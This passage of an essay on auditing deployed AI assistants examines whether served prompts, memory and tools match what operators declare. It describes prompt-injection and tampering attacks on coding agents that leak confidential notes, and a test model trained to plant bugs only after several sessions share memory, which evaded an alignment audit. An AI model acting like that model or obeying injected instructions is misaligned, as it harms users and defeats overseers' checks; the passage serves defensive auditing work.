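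An assistant may have an email tool even if no email arrives. The model may have declined to use it, the tool may need the user's permission, or the operator may offer it only to claimants who have signed in. Of the five assistants that Jarin and colleagues studied, only Gemini sent emails on its own, but the other four may also have had an email tool. A setting that forbids tool calls isn't conclusive either, because some relays returned tool calls despite it.

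One action can test for both a tool and memory. The researchers asked Gemini to send emails and counted a planted fact only if it appeared in the email they received and nowhere in the current session. Gemini's emails included 59 of the 83 facts at least once, among them a home address and immigration status. Receiving the emails showed that Gemini could use an email tool, and the facts in them showed that saved information had reached the model.

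Some tools leave no trace outside the conversation. To test for a tool that runs code, the auditor could ask the system for the SHA-256 digest of a random string. Working out the digest in text would take a model a very large number of steps, so a correct answer is good evidence that a program computed it. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a tool, because the model may have tried to answer without using it.

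### Checking the state before every request

A cooperating operator can offer better evidence than these outside tests. A fixed digest doesn't work for memory, which changes with use, but software can compute a new digest after each authorised change. In *ELEPHANTAGENT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents and tested it on DeepSeek's software for running coding agents.

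ElephantAgent covers the tools' names, descriptions, input formats and permissions (T), together with the memory (M). M consists of the instruction files, the record of the conversation, and any notes or other files that the operator has chosen to protect. At step t, the digest is

h_t = H(T_t, M_t)

The check works as follows:

1. A trusted person approves the starting state, and ElephantAgent records its digest as the first entry in a ledger on separate protected hardware.
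2. Before each request, a program inside an enclave recomputes the digest from the current tools and memory and asks the ledger for its latest entry. It sends a random number with this question, so nobody can answer with an old reply.
3. If the two digests match, the model receives exactly the content that the program checked. If they differ, the request stops.
4. After the request, the program works out the new state, including new messages and notes, and adds its digest to the ledger. Only then does it save the change.

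If a person has to edit an instruction file by hand, they then approve the exact old and new text. The approval covers only that change, which enters the ledger with the next request's new messages and notes.

Jin and colleagues compared ElephantAgent with five other defences against two attacks. In the first, an outside tool changed its description after approval so that the agent would pass on confidential notes. The unprotected agent leaked the notes in five of ten trials. It leaked nothing when protected by ElephantAgent or by two of the other defences. In the second, the attacker restored an old instruction file that still approved an outside service for confidential work. Nothing in the old file was malicious, and its signatures were still valid. The agent leaked in seven to ten of the ten trials under each of the other five defences, and in none under ElephantAgent.

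The second comparison is a little unfair, because the other systems check the content or origin of text and aren't designed to check whether it is the latest version. Still, it shows why the ledger has to be kept off the agent's own machine. A digest stored beside the memory would have reverted to its old value along with the memory. Coding tasks took only 2% to 7% longer.

For an auditor, ElephantAgent's main weakness is that it checks whether somebody approved the state, not whether the operator declared it. If the benefits operator approved a store of notes on the first day and left it off the public table, every later check would pass. The auditor would have to read the starting state herself. After that, she could use the ledger to check whether the tools and memory had changed outside the approved process.

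Harmful text can also enter through normal use. In another test, an attacker added an instruction to a web notice that the agent was supposed to read. ElephantAgent recorded it as an ordinary tool result, so the digest matched from then on. The landlord's letter would get into the benefits assistant's notes in the same way. The digest also matched in all ten trials in which the attacker altered a file in the agent's working folder, which the digest doesn't cover. But the ledger preserves the order of events, which helps trace an attack afterwards. Given the recorded history, GPT-6 Astra identified the step at which the instruction had entered in all ten attacked sessions and raised no alarm in ten clean ones.

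### A declared memory that did not work

Internal records can also show that a declared component never worked. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built an AI companion, Lita, and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues in Japan. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, they compared Lita's descriptions of itself with its source code and its log of every write to memory. Lita's long-term memory had three layers: facts about each user, patterns in the user's behaviour, and first-person notes on how Lita had changed.

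The second and third layers were supposed to merge repeated observations and increase the confidence assigned to them. In 586 writes, this never happened. The software compared two entries by splitting them into words at the spaces and looking for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each entry counted as one long word and no pair could match.

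The users couldn't see the fault. They rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although the layer meant to provide it had discarded 73.6% of its observations. They could ask for a list of what Lita had stored about them, but the list didn't include the discarded observations. The builders found the fault only when they audited the logs months later.

Ikeda and Ishikawa judge each of Lita's claims to be supported, contradicted or unresolved. The claim to remember past conversations is supported, because all 253 stored facts survived. The records contradict the claim that observations accumulated as designed. Whether Lita understood its users' interests is unresolved, since the observations that survived still reached the model and may have been enough. The study covers one small system, and its anonymous questionnaire can't be matched to individual logs,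 but these three verdicts would suit other audits. If the benefits auditor planted several phrases and recovered none, the claim of "no persistent memory" would be unresolved until she had seen the records.

### Behaviour that needs several sessions

Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test model that the company trained to put bugs into code only after several sessions had used the same external memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect the model, but its monitoring of the model's activity did. Single-session tests that each start with an empty memory file can't trigger this kind of behaviour, however many are run.

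Examining the model's internals may not help either. In an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that its investigations of that model's internals would probably miss misbehaviour that was inactive in the situations studied.

Resetting the system between tests is therefore the right way to find out whether information carries over, but evaluating a product that keeps its memory in normal use also requires tests that run over several sessions with the same memory. If the benefits operator added memory to its assistant, an evaluator could follow one invented claimant from his first question about rent to his appeal some weeks later and judge the advice at each step.

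## What a mismatch does to an evaluation's conclusions

Somebody who trusts a system because it did well in an evaluation is relying on three premises:

1. The evaluated configuration showed some property, such as refusing 96% of the requests it should refuse.
2. The evaluated configuration was the declared one.
3. The served configuration is also the declared one.

If all three premises are true, users get a system with that property. The first premise can fail because of poor test questions or scoring, which evaluators already look out for. A mismatch makes the second or third premise false. The conclusion may still be true, but the evaluation is no longer a good reason to believe it.

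### When the second or third premise fails

Suppose the benefits assistant had an undeclared instruction during its evaluation to look up every figure twice, and the operator removed the instruction before launch. The second premise is then false. An auditor who inspected the public assistant would find that it matched the declaration. But nobody has tested that version, and it may get more benefit rates wrong than the evaluated version did.

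If only the third premise is false, the result is correct for the declared configuration and other researchers could repeat it, but users get a different system. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding agent worse but did not affect its API. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the agent less wordy.

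A coding evaluation run through the API in February could have stayed accurate for API customers while Claude Code users got worse results. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

When both premises are false, the result can still describe what users get if the evaluation and the public service included the same undeclared component. An evaluation of GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August 2025 probably included the same hidden prompt that other API customers received. Its results would have applied to those customers even if the evaluator had declared "no system prompt". But the false declaration would mislead anyone who used it to rebuild the system or explain the results.

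| Evaluated as declared? | Served as declared? | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The system users meet |
| No | Yes | A system that users do not meet |
| Yes | No | The declared system, which users do not meet |
| No | No | The system users meet, but only if both had the same undeclared components |

Outsiders can rarely confirm the third premise from public documents. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviewed nine AI providers and found that seven published quantitative safety results and six compared the safety of successive versions, but it found no link between those results and the version being served. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* looked for the same link in the documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None documented both the full chain from an evaluated version to the served one and which changes would trigger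 a new evaluation.

### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Some evaluation claims are about a model, such as "this model can solve hard programming tasks", and others are about a whole system, such as "this assistant refuses to help with fraud". A model can't run without some template and settings, so a claim about a model alone describes how its weights behave across a range of configurations. A hidden prompt weakens such a claim less if the claimed property varies little between prompts.

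*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measures how much models vary in how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones and in how readily they refuse requests of any kind. A plain refusal rate mixes the two, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on the unsafe ones.

To separate them, let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

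d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, such as prompts that stressed answering, refusing or asking for clarification. The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′ (how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones) and a much larger one on c (how reluctant it is to refuse). c fell from 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering to 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell for every model. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, this drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Making the instructions more explicit also lowered c but had no reliable effect on d′.

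The figures in *PsychoSafe* (2026) fit this pattern. A safety prompt, with no further training, raised one model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% for unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% for harmless requests that looked unsafe. By the formulas above, c fell from about 0.44 to −0.04, while d′ rose only from about 1.34 to 1.50. With 450 test requests, chance could explain the rise in d′.

If an evaluator discovers a hidden safety prompt, her refusal rate is therefore probably less reliable than her finding that the model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests well. This is only an average tendency. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a small language model classified the answers. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample of 105 answers. Each prompt in the study also had a single purpose, whereas a product's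 prompt usually has many.

Safety and capability claims can also be wrong in different ways. A capability claim usually states that a system *can* do something, so one genuine success supports it. If an undeclared search tool found the answer, the success still shows what the system can do, but it may be little evidence of what the model can do alone. A failure is weaker evidence, because the same model might succeed with better software around it.

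A safety claim usually states that a system does not do something, or does it rarely. The claim covers every request in scope, so a hidden component that reaches only a few users can make it false. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a hidden refusal instruction is more worrying than a hidden tool, because it can make a model look incapable when it is only refusing. A hidden tool would more likely make the model look too dangerous and lead to unnecessary caution.

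### How far a system prompt shifts answers

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether models respond differently when they learn who the user is from the system prompt rather than from the user. They asked six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to describe 50 demographic groups, and varied which group the user supposedly belonged to. They stated the user's group either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, as in "I am a Christian". A classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

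For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score for any audience from the highest, then averaged these ranges. A large average means that the descriptions depend heavily on the supposed reader. The average was higher when the system prompt identified the user than when the user did, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o-mini, there was practically no difference (−0.003). Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt presented the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user claimed that identity.

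The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, which covered areas such as healthcare and social services. For five of the six models, the rankings moved further from the baseline when the user was identified in the system prompt than in the message. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second and third patients depending on whether the system prompt or the message identified the user as Black, although the user's identity had no bearing on the patients' needs.

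Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to the position of the information, but their design doesn't isolate position, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity" and the user's message didn't. That instruction could explain much of the hostility towards centrists. The confound matters less to an auditor, who wants to know what a short hidden prompt can do, whatever the reason. But the models date from 2024, so the exact sizes of the differences may not apply to current models.

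### What one sentence of memory changed

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, isolated the effect of memory more cleanly. An agent answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections with a fixed system prompt and a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Hagar changed only a short note about the user, which the software placed in a hidden message before the question. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times with each of nine kinds of note and ten times with no note, for 3,000 answers in all.

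| Note about the user | What Hagar measured | Change from no note |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a named publisher | Publisher among the first three sources cited | +33 to +39 percentage points |
| Is a Republican | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.125 to the right |
| Is a Democrat | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.035 to the left, which may be chance |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and has a theory about election integrity | Political balance of the first three sources | 0.123 to the right |
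| Same note on distrust | Article with false or conspiracy claims cited anywhere | +6.3 percentage points |
| Keeps a houseplant | All of these measures | None detectable |

The balance scale runs from −1, when all three sources lean left, to 1, when all lean right. A shift of 0.125 is like replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one answer out of five.

The increase of 6.3 points hides large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of answers without the note and 54% with it. The three OpenAI models never cited it. The same undeclared note could therefore overturn a conclusion about one model without affecting a conclusion about another. The changes are not all harmful, because citing an article doesn't always mean endorsing it and some users may want their favourite publisher first.

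Hagar's notes were very short, and the agent ran in research software. Commercial products store longer and messier memories, which could have larger or smaller effects. But an evaluator who tests such a product only from new accounts measures the condition without notes, and her results might not hold for someone who has used the product for a month.

### A refusal rate that describes no user

In another invented case, the benefits assistant is supposed to refuse help with fraud, such as hiding savings from the benefits office. An evaluator sends 500 requests for such help, and the assistant refuses 480 (96%). She later learns that a hidden safety prompt accompanied every request. When she repeats the requests without it, the assistant refuses 405 (81%).

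The operator's logs show that only 40% of served requests carry the prompt, because one of its two groups of servers never received the update. The true rate for the public is

0.40 × 96% + 0.60 × 81% = 87%

The published result suggested that the assistant helps with 4 fraudulent requests in 100, but it actually helps with 13 on average. The average also doesn't show which users get which version. The assistant refuses 96% of these requests on one group of servers and 81% on the other, so the average refusal rate of 87% isn't accurate for either group.

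This calculation assumes that both groups of servers receive similar requests. If a filter added the prompt only when a message mentioned savings, the evaluator would need separate refusal rates for those messages and for the rest, because the 96% and 81% rates might not apply to both kinds of message.

### Deciding whether the difference is material

Whether a difference is material depends on its size and on the evaluation's conclusion. Suppose the evaluation concluded that the assistant met a standard of 90% refusals. Allowing for chance in the two samples of 500, the public rate is between about 85% and 89%, so the assistant fails the standard and the hidden prompt is material. If the standard had been 80%, the average would still have passed, but the rate on the servers without the prompt would have been too close to 80% to tell whether they passed.

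With a standard of 90%, the public average passes only if the prompt reaches at least 60% of requests (0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 81% = 90%). An operator that disputed the logged share of 40% would therefore have to show that the true share was at least 60%.

The evaluator can measure the component's effect by running the same questions with and without it, as long as nothing else changes. She should mix the two versions in random order, because otherwise an update to the provider's model halfway through could affect one version more than the other. She also needs enough questions. If she had sent only 50 requests without the prompt and the assistant had refused 41, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%, so the rerun would not have settled the matter.

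The rerun should also include legitimate questions, since a safety prompt may make the assistant refuse them. For example, a claimant who asks how savings affect his housing support may look a little like one who wants to hide his savings.

Two configurations can also have the same refusal rate and treat different people differently. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed AI systems, proposes a simple measure that would reveal this. If g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that two versions choose for request x, such as answering or refusing, the measure is the share of requests on which they disagree:

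D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

If a prompt switched 5% of all requests from answered to refused and another 5% from refused to answered, the refusal rate would stay the same, but D, the share of requests that only one version answers, would be 10%. Somebody should read the requests whose outcomes changed, but a D above zero is not in itself a failure, since the new outcomes may be better. D misses an error such as a wrong benefit rate if the assistant answers in both versions. Because models choose words at random, the evaluator should first compute D for two runs of the same configuration to see how much disagreement arises without any change.

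A finding that a component is immaterial applies only to the tests that were rerun. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt on 16 April limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, much like the undeclared instruction in the benefits example. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks and seen no decline. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to that prompt.

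### What a clean check can rule out

An auditor may look for an undeclared component in many sessions and never find one. If the component affects a share p of sessions and she notices it in a share d of those, the probability of catching it at least once in n independent sessions is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If a mismatch affects 2% of sessions and an evaluator would notice every affected session, she needs to review 149 sessions for a 95% chance of catching one, because the chance that none of them is affected, 0.98¹⁴⁹, is just under 5%. If she would notice only half of the affected sessions, she needs 299.

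After 149 clean sessions, an auditor can say that a component affecting 2% or more of sessions would probably have shown up, but not that there is a 95% chance that no component exists. A component that affected 1% of sessions would still have a 22% chance of going undetected. The sessions must also be a fair sample of what users get. Sessions from a single account may all get the same version, and sessions run in March can't reveal an edit made in April. The auditor's test also needs a low rate of false alarms, since a rate of 1% per session would produce at least one false alarm in 78% of clean audits of this size.

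A clean check also limits how wrong an average can be. A component that affects fewer than 2% of sessions can't move the refusal rate by more than two percentage points, even if it reverses the decision in all of them. If the standard is 90% and the measured rate is 96%, an error of that size wouldn't change whether the system passes. This is less reassuring if the affected sessions all belong to the same group of people, such as claimants whose landlords sent in letters, or if a single failure could do serious harm.

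### Two objections to checking configurations

Hosted systems generally change often. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Silent Updates*, one kind of Gemini model name always points to the latest stable version. Requiring configurations to match might therefore seem to void every evaluation within days.

An evaluation's result can still apply to the system people use even if its configuration differs from the one tested, as long as the differences don't affect the conclusion. For example, a new date line in the prompt or a faster processor may not change a refusal rate, and an evaluator can check this with a short rerun. She can also state which dates and versions her result covers, so that a later change limits the result's scope without making it false.

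This reply works only if somebody finds out about the changes. Otherwise, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, an auditor must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code also shows that a developer can know about a change, test it for weeks and still misjudge its effect. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring digests to stay identical forever, but it gives little reason not to record and test changes.

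Another objection is that only behaviour matters. If the public assistant answers well, a claimant has no reason to care which prompt produced the answers, so the auditor should test the public system and ignore its declaration. This objection is fairly strong, because testing the public system directly does not rely on the second and third premises. It may well be the better choice when an auditor can do only one kind of work.

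However, nobody can observe every answer. To predict from 500 test answers what advice a claimant will receive next week, the auditor has to assume that the claimant will use the same system. Hagar's agent cited different sources for identical questions and search results because of one hidden sentence, so tests from a new account would not have revealed what another user saw. The operator also can't tell from behaviour alone what to repair. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found that answers varied between hosts of DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service and over 30 days. It could not attribute these differences to a cause because no public record tied the services to particular versions.

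### Wording the report

Financial auditors have long had to report on accounts that are partly wrong or that they could only partly check. IAASA, Ireland's supervisory authority for auditors, covers these cases in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). The standard sorts problems by whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and by how far the effects spread. Effects are *pervasive* if, for example, they extend beyond specific items or could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts.

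| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a *qualified opinion*, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In an *adverse opinion*, the auditor rejects them. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

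A *scope limitation* occurs when an auditor can't get the evidence she needs. The records may have burned, she may have been appointed too late to watch the stock count, or management may have kept her away from it. An evaluator is in much the same position if nobody saved the requests during the test or the operator won't release its logs. Being unable to carry out one procedure doesn't count as a limitation if another provides enough evidence. An evaluator who can't read a provider's logs might rely on an attested machine instead.

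When management limits the scope of an audit, the auditor must ask it to remove the limit. If it refuses, she normally informs the people who oversee management and looks for other evidence. If she finds none and the possible effects are pervasive, she must withdraw from the audit or, if she can't, disclaim an opinion. An AI evaluator could adopt these steps almost unchanged, which would discourage an operator from withholding its logs to get a milder report.

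IAASA also requires an auditor giving a qualified opinion to write "except for" and name the problem, because phrases such as "subject to" are not clear or forceful enough. If she found an error in specific amounts, she must state its financial effect or explain that calculating it was impracticable. If she only lacked evidence, she writes "except for the possible effects". AI evaluators could use the same distinction, because a caveat such as "results may vary in deployment" appears equally true of a system with a known hidden prompt and of one that nobody has checked.

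For the benefits assistant, suitable wordings might run as follows:

| What the evaluator established | Wording |
|---|---|
| Both configurations matched the declaration | "The assistant that answered the public from 1 to 31 March had the configuration we evaluated. In our tests it refused 96% of requests for help with fraud." |
| A difference exists, but reruns found it immaterial | "The public assistant has an added line about the length of answers. We repeated our tests with and without it, and no conclusion in this report changed." |
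| A material difference affects one topic | "Except for advice on savings, where an undeclared instruction raised the error rate from 3% to 9%, our results apply to the public assistant." |
| She could not check one component | "Except for the possible effects of the pensions lookup tool, whose program we could not inspect, our results apply to the public assistant." |
| A material difference affects most answers | "Our results do not describe the public assistant, which has a different system prompt." |
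| She could not check something that might affect most answers | "We reach no conclusion about the public assistant. Our results apply only to the system we ran on 3 March." |

The analogy with accounts has limits. A company's accounts cover a finished period and can't change after the audit, while people read an evaluation to learn about a system that is still running. Accountants also have detailed rules for what correct accounts look like, whereas AI evaluators usually have to choose their own threshold for a material difference. They should set it before they see the rerun. Otherwise, they may be tempted to call an awkward difference immaterial.

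The 580 unexplained tokens in the benefits assistant's input on every request could be a second system prompt, which might affect any answer. An evaluator who knew only the token count should therefore give no conclusion about the public assistant. If the operator then released the text and it turned out to be a glossary of benefit terms, she could rerun her tests with and without it. Depending on the results, she might be able to move up to the second wording in the table.

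## Who must declare the configuration, and who may check it

An evaluator can report that the public assistant had the configuration she tested only if someone tells her the assistant's configuration and lets her check it. Companies publish a lot about their safety tests but very little that connects those tests to the system customers use. Most legal duties concern the model, so evaluators usually have to negotiate for information about the prompts, memory and tools used with it.

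### What companies publish

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets three conditions for linking a published safety evaluation to a running system. The company's public documents must:

1. identify the exact version it evaluated
2. give an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that is answering requests
3. explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims.

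None of the 13 companies in the review met all three conditions. The third is easy to overlook. A provider could name the same version in its safety report and its API, then add a filter without changing the name, and nobody outside the company would know whether the old results still applied.

The paper also describes four small probes of live services. One looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing. A simple refusal rate would miss these, so an assistant could seem less careful than before when it had only stopped refusing outright. The other three found the differences between hosts, languages and dates already mentioned. The differences between dates appeared under settings meant to remove randomness. The probes illustrate why the missing link matters, but four are too few to show how common such variation is.

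A separate scorecard in *Silent Updates* shows where the link is incomplete for nine developers. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of the versions that their undated names currently point to. Only Anthropic names an exact version that it evaluated, and outsiders can't confirm that the API serves that version. One person did the scoring, so small differences between companies deserve little weight. The finding that no company has a complete link is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a second author audited the evidence.

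OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it may not describe the version customers use.

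Chatbots are even harder to trace. None of the seven companies in the sample with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version its chatbot is running.

Technical limits are not the main obstacle to checking a configuration. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each deployment by a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who records the digest can later check that she is using an identical deployment, although the digest would not cover a system prompt that an operator sends with each request.

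### Permission to run tests

Outsiders may also need permission to test a system. *Silent Updates* reports that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict uses that compete with their products. The scorecard treats both kinds of clause alike, which seems harsh, since a ban on building a rival product doesn't obviously stop a university from auditing a chatbot.

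Still, a vague clause can deter people. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Cohere has the clearest ban and also had the highest percentage score for transparency, so a company can publish a lot about itself while forbidding others to check it.

*Silent Updates* proposes a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics. To qualify, they might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. If the benefits auditor had to give this notice before her tests, the operator could prepare for them.

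### What the EU's rules cover

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the EU AI Act requires model providers to document the architecture, training process and data handling. Providers of models that are used in high-risk applications, or that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, must also assess the risks and show through ongoing audits that they comply.

Much of this documentation goes to regulators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) includes a standard form for describing a model, and authorities can request the information when they need it for their supervisory work, including checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. If the benefits assistant counted as high-risk, a regulator examining its operator could therefore ask the model's provider for information, but would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

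Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as guidance on how to comply with the Act. The Code still has some effect on companies that don't sign, because the Commission expects them to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's.

The Code's Safety and Security Chapter (2025) applies to providers of the models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But the same passage says that a provider's risk assessment should consider the system architecture and other software that the model may become part of, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. These could include memory and tools, but the passage doesn't ask the provider to list the memory and tools in each product.

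The Code is more explicit about the system prompt. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing how the signatory intends the model to behave. This must include the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt". The Code doesn't specify which prompt, although one model can run with many.

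Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a signatory must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model. The report is meant to let the AI Office judge whether a company's safety measures suit the risks, and a single prompt could mislead it. For example, Chan found that Grok 4's chatbot prompt contained an instruction on partisan political questions that the API's prompt lacked. Chan's reading of the Code is persuasive but not binding, and a company could object that the Code uses the singular. Chan suggests that the AI Office could then request the other prompts under Measure 10.1, which covers detailed descriptions of how a model fits into AI systems.

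Somebody also has to check that the reported prompts are the ones in use. Chan suggests comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the products. A large discrepancy would be a good reason to question the report, but it wouldn't prove the report false, because models sometimes output instructions that aren't in their actual prompts.

The list in Measure 7.1 doesn't mention memory, retrieval or tools, but the Code's definition of a system prompt includes "contextual information" that the model gets before the user's interaction begins. That definition might cover notes that software pastes in at the start of a conversation, but it would not cover notes that the model fetches with a tool halfway through.

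For most products, the larger gap is the operator's prompt. Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't require the prompts of companies that build on somebody else's model, because the model's provider can't foresee those prompts and the companies have little reason to sign the Code. So the provider of the benefits assistant's model would report its own prompts to the AI Office, but the Code wouldn't require anyone to report the operator's 412-token prompt.

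### When a change requires a new declaration

The Safety and Security Chapter treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life and asks providers to keep assessing whether their safety measures work. It is less clear which changes require a new evaluation. *Silent Updates* points out that current rules rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to measurable changes in behaviour. The Commission's guidelines offer a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training. An operator can rewrite its whole system prompt without any training, so the change would not count towards such a threshold.

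According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires model providers to assess systemic risks, show that their development followed safety standards, and disclose and justify any "substantial modification". In their summary of the law, they don't mention prompts, memory or tools, or say whether changing one of them could count as substantial.

*Silent Updates* proposes three kinds of trigger to replace such wording:

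| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of questions | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule or set of tools | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

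The component trigger would be the most useful for checking configurations, because it doesn't depend on the company's judgement of a change's effect. Anthropic tested its 100-word limit for Claude Code for weeks and saw no decline, but it would still have had to disclose the new line under this rule. The proposal should add persistent memory to its list of components. The rule would also need an exception for routine changes such as the date, or there would be too many disclosures to read.

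The other two triggers need numerical thresholds, and *Silent Updates* gives only illustrative ones. A fixed set of questions can also be gamed, so the paper suggests changing the questions from time to time or letting qualified outsiders use private ones.

### Written assurances from developers

Outside evaluators often depend on the developer for facts they can't observe. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI agents, runs some evaluations in partnership with developers. Its *Evaluation reports* lists the GPT-5 report of 7 August 2025 as one of these. For that evaluation, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

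METR published a summary of such assurances in its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results
- it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

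METR had not independently verified these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. They suited its purpose of estimating how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. The summary omits much of what is needed to check a configuration, such as what text OpenAI's API added to METR's requests, which filters applied, and whether customers would get the same version.

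METR's main result also came from its own agent software rather than Codex, the coding product the model was built for. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the agent completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. With Codex's software, the estimate was under an hour, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks. The higher figure is the right one to use as an upper limit on capability, but Codex customers who relied on it would probably expect too much of the product.

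By June 2026, OpenAI was providing more of the surrounding software. METR (2026) reports that, for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it received access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, along with updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex's software for outside assessors. With such a guide, an evaluator can try to rebuild the product's configuration instead of guessing it, but she still has to take the developer's word that the guide matches the product.

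Both evaluations took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published reports. METR discloses this at the top of each report. Readers should keep this in mind, especially when a report doesn't mention something that would embarrass the company.

An auditor could ask for assurances about the configuration itself. The provider of the benefits assistant's model might sign statements such as these:

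- "From 1 to 31 March, we added no text to this account's requests except the tool prompt described in our documentation."
- "The evaluator's account had the same filters as the public service."
- "We stored no information from one session for use in another."

These are still only the provider's word, but a single genuine log entry could prove one false.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside the company can check some of its statements themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried this in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees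 accompanied them on site.

The pilot concerned OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A reviewer with similar access to the software that serves customers could look directly for undeclared instructions by reading the code that adds text to each request.

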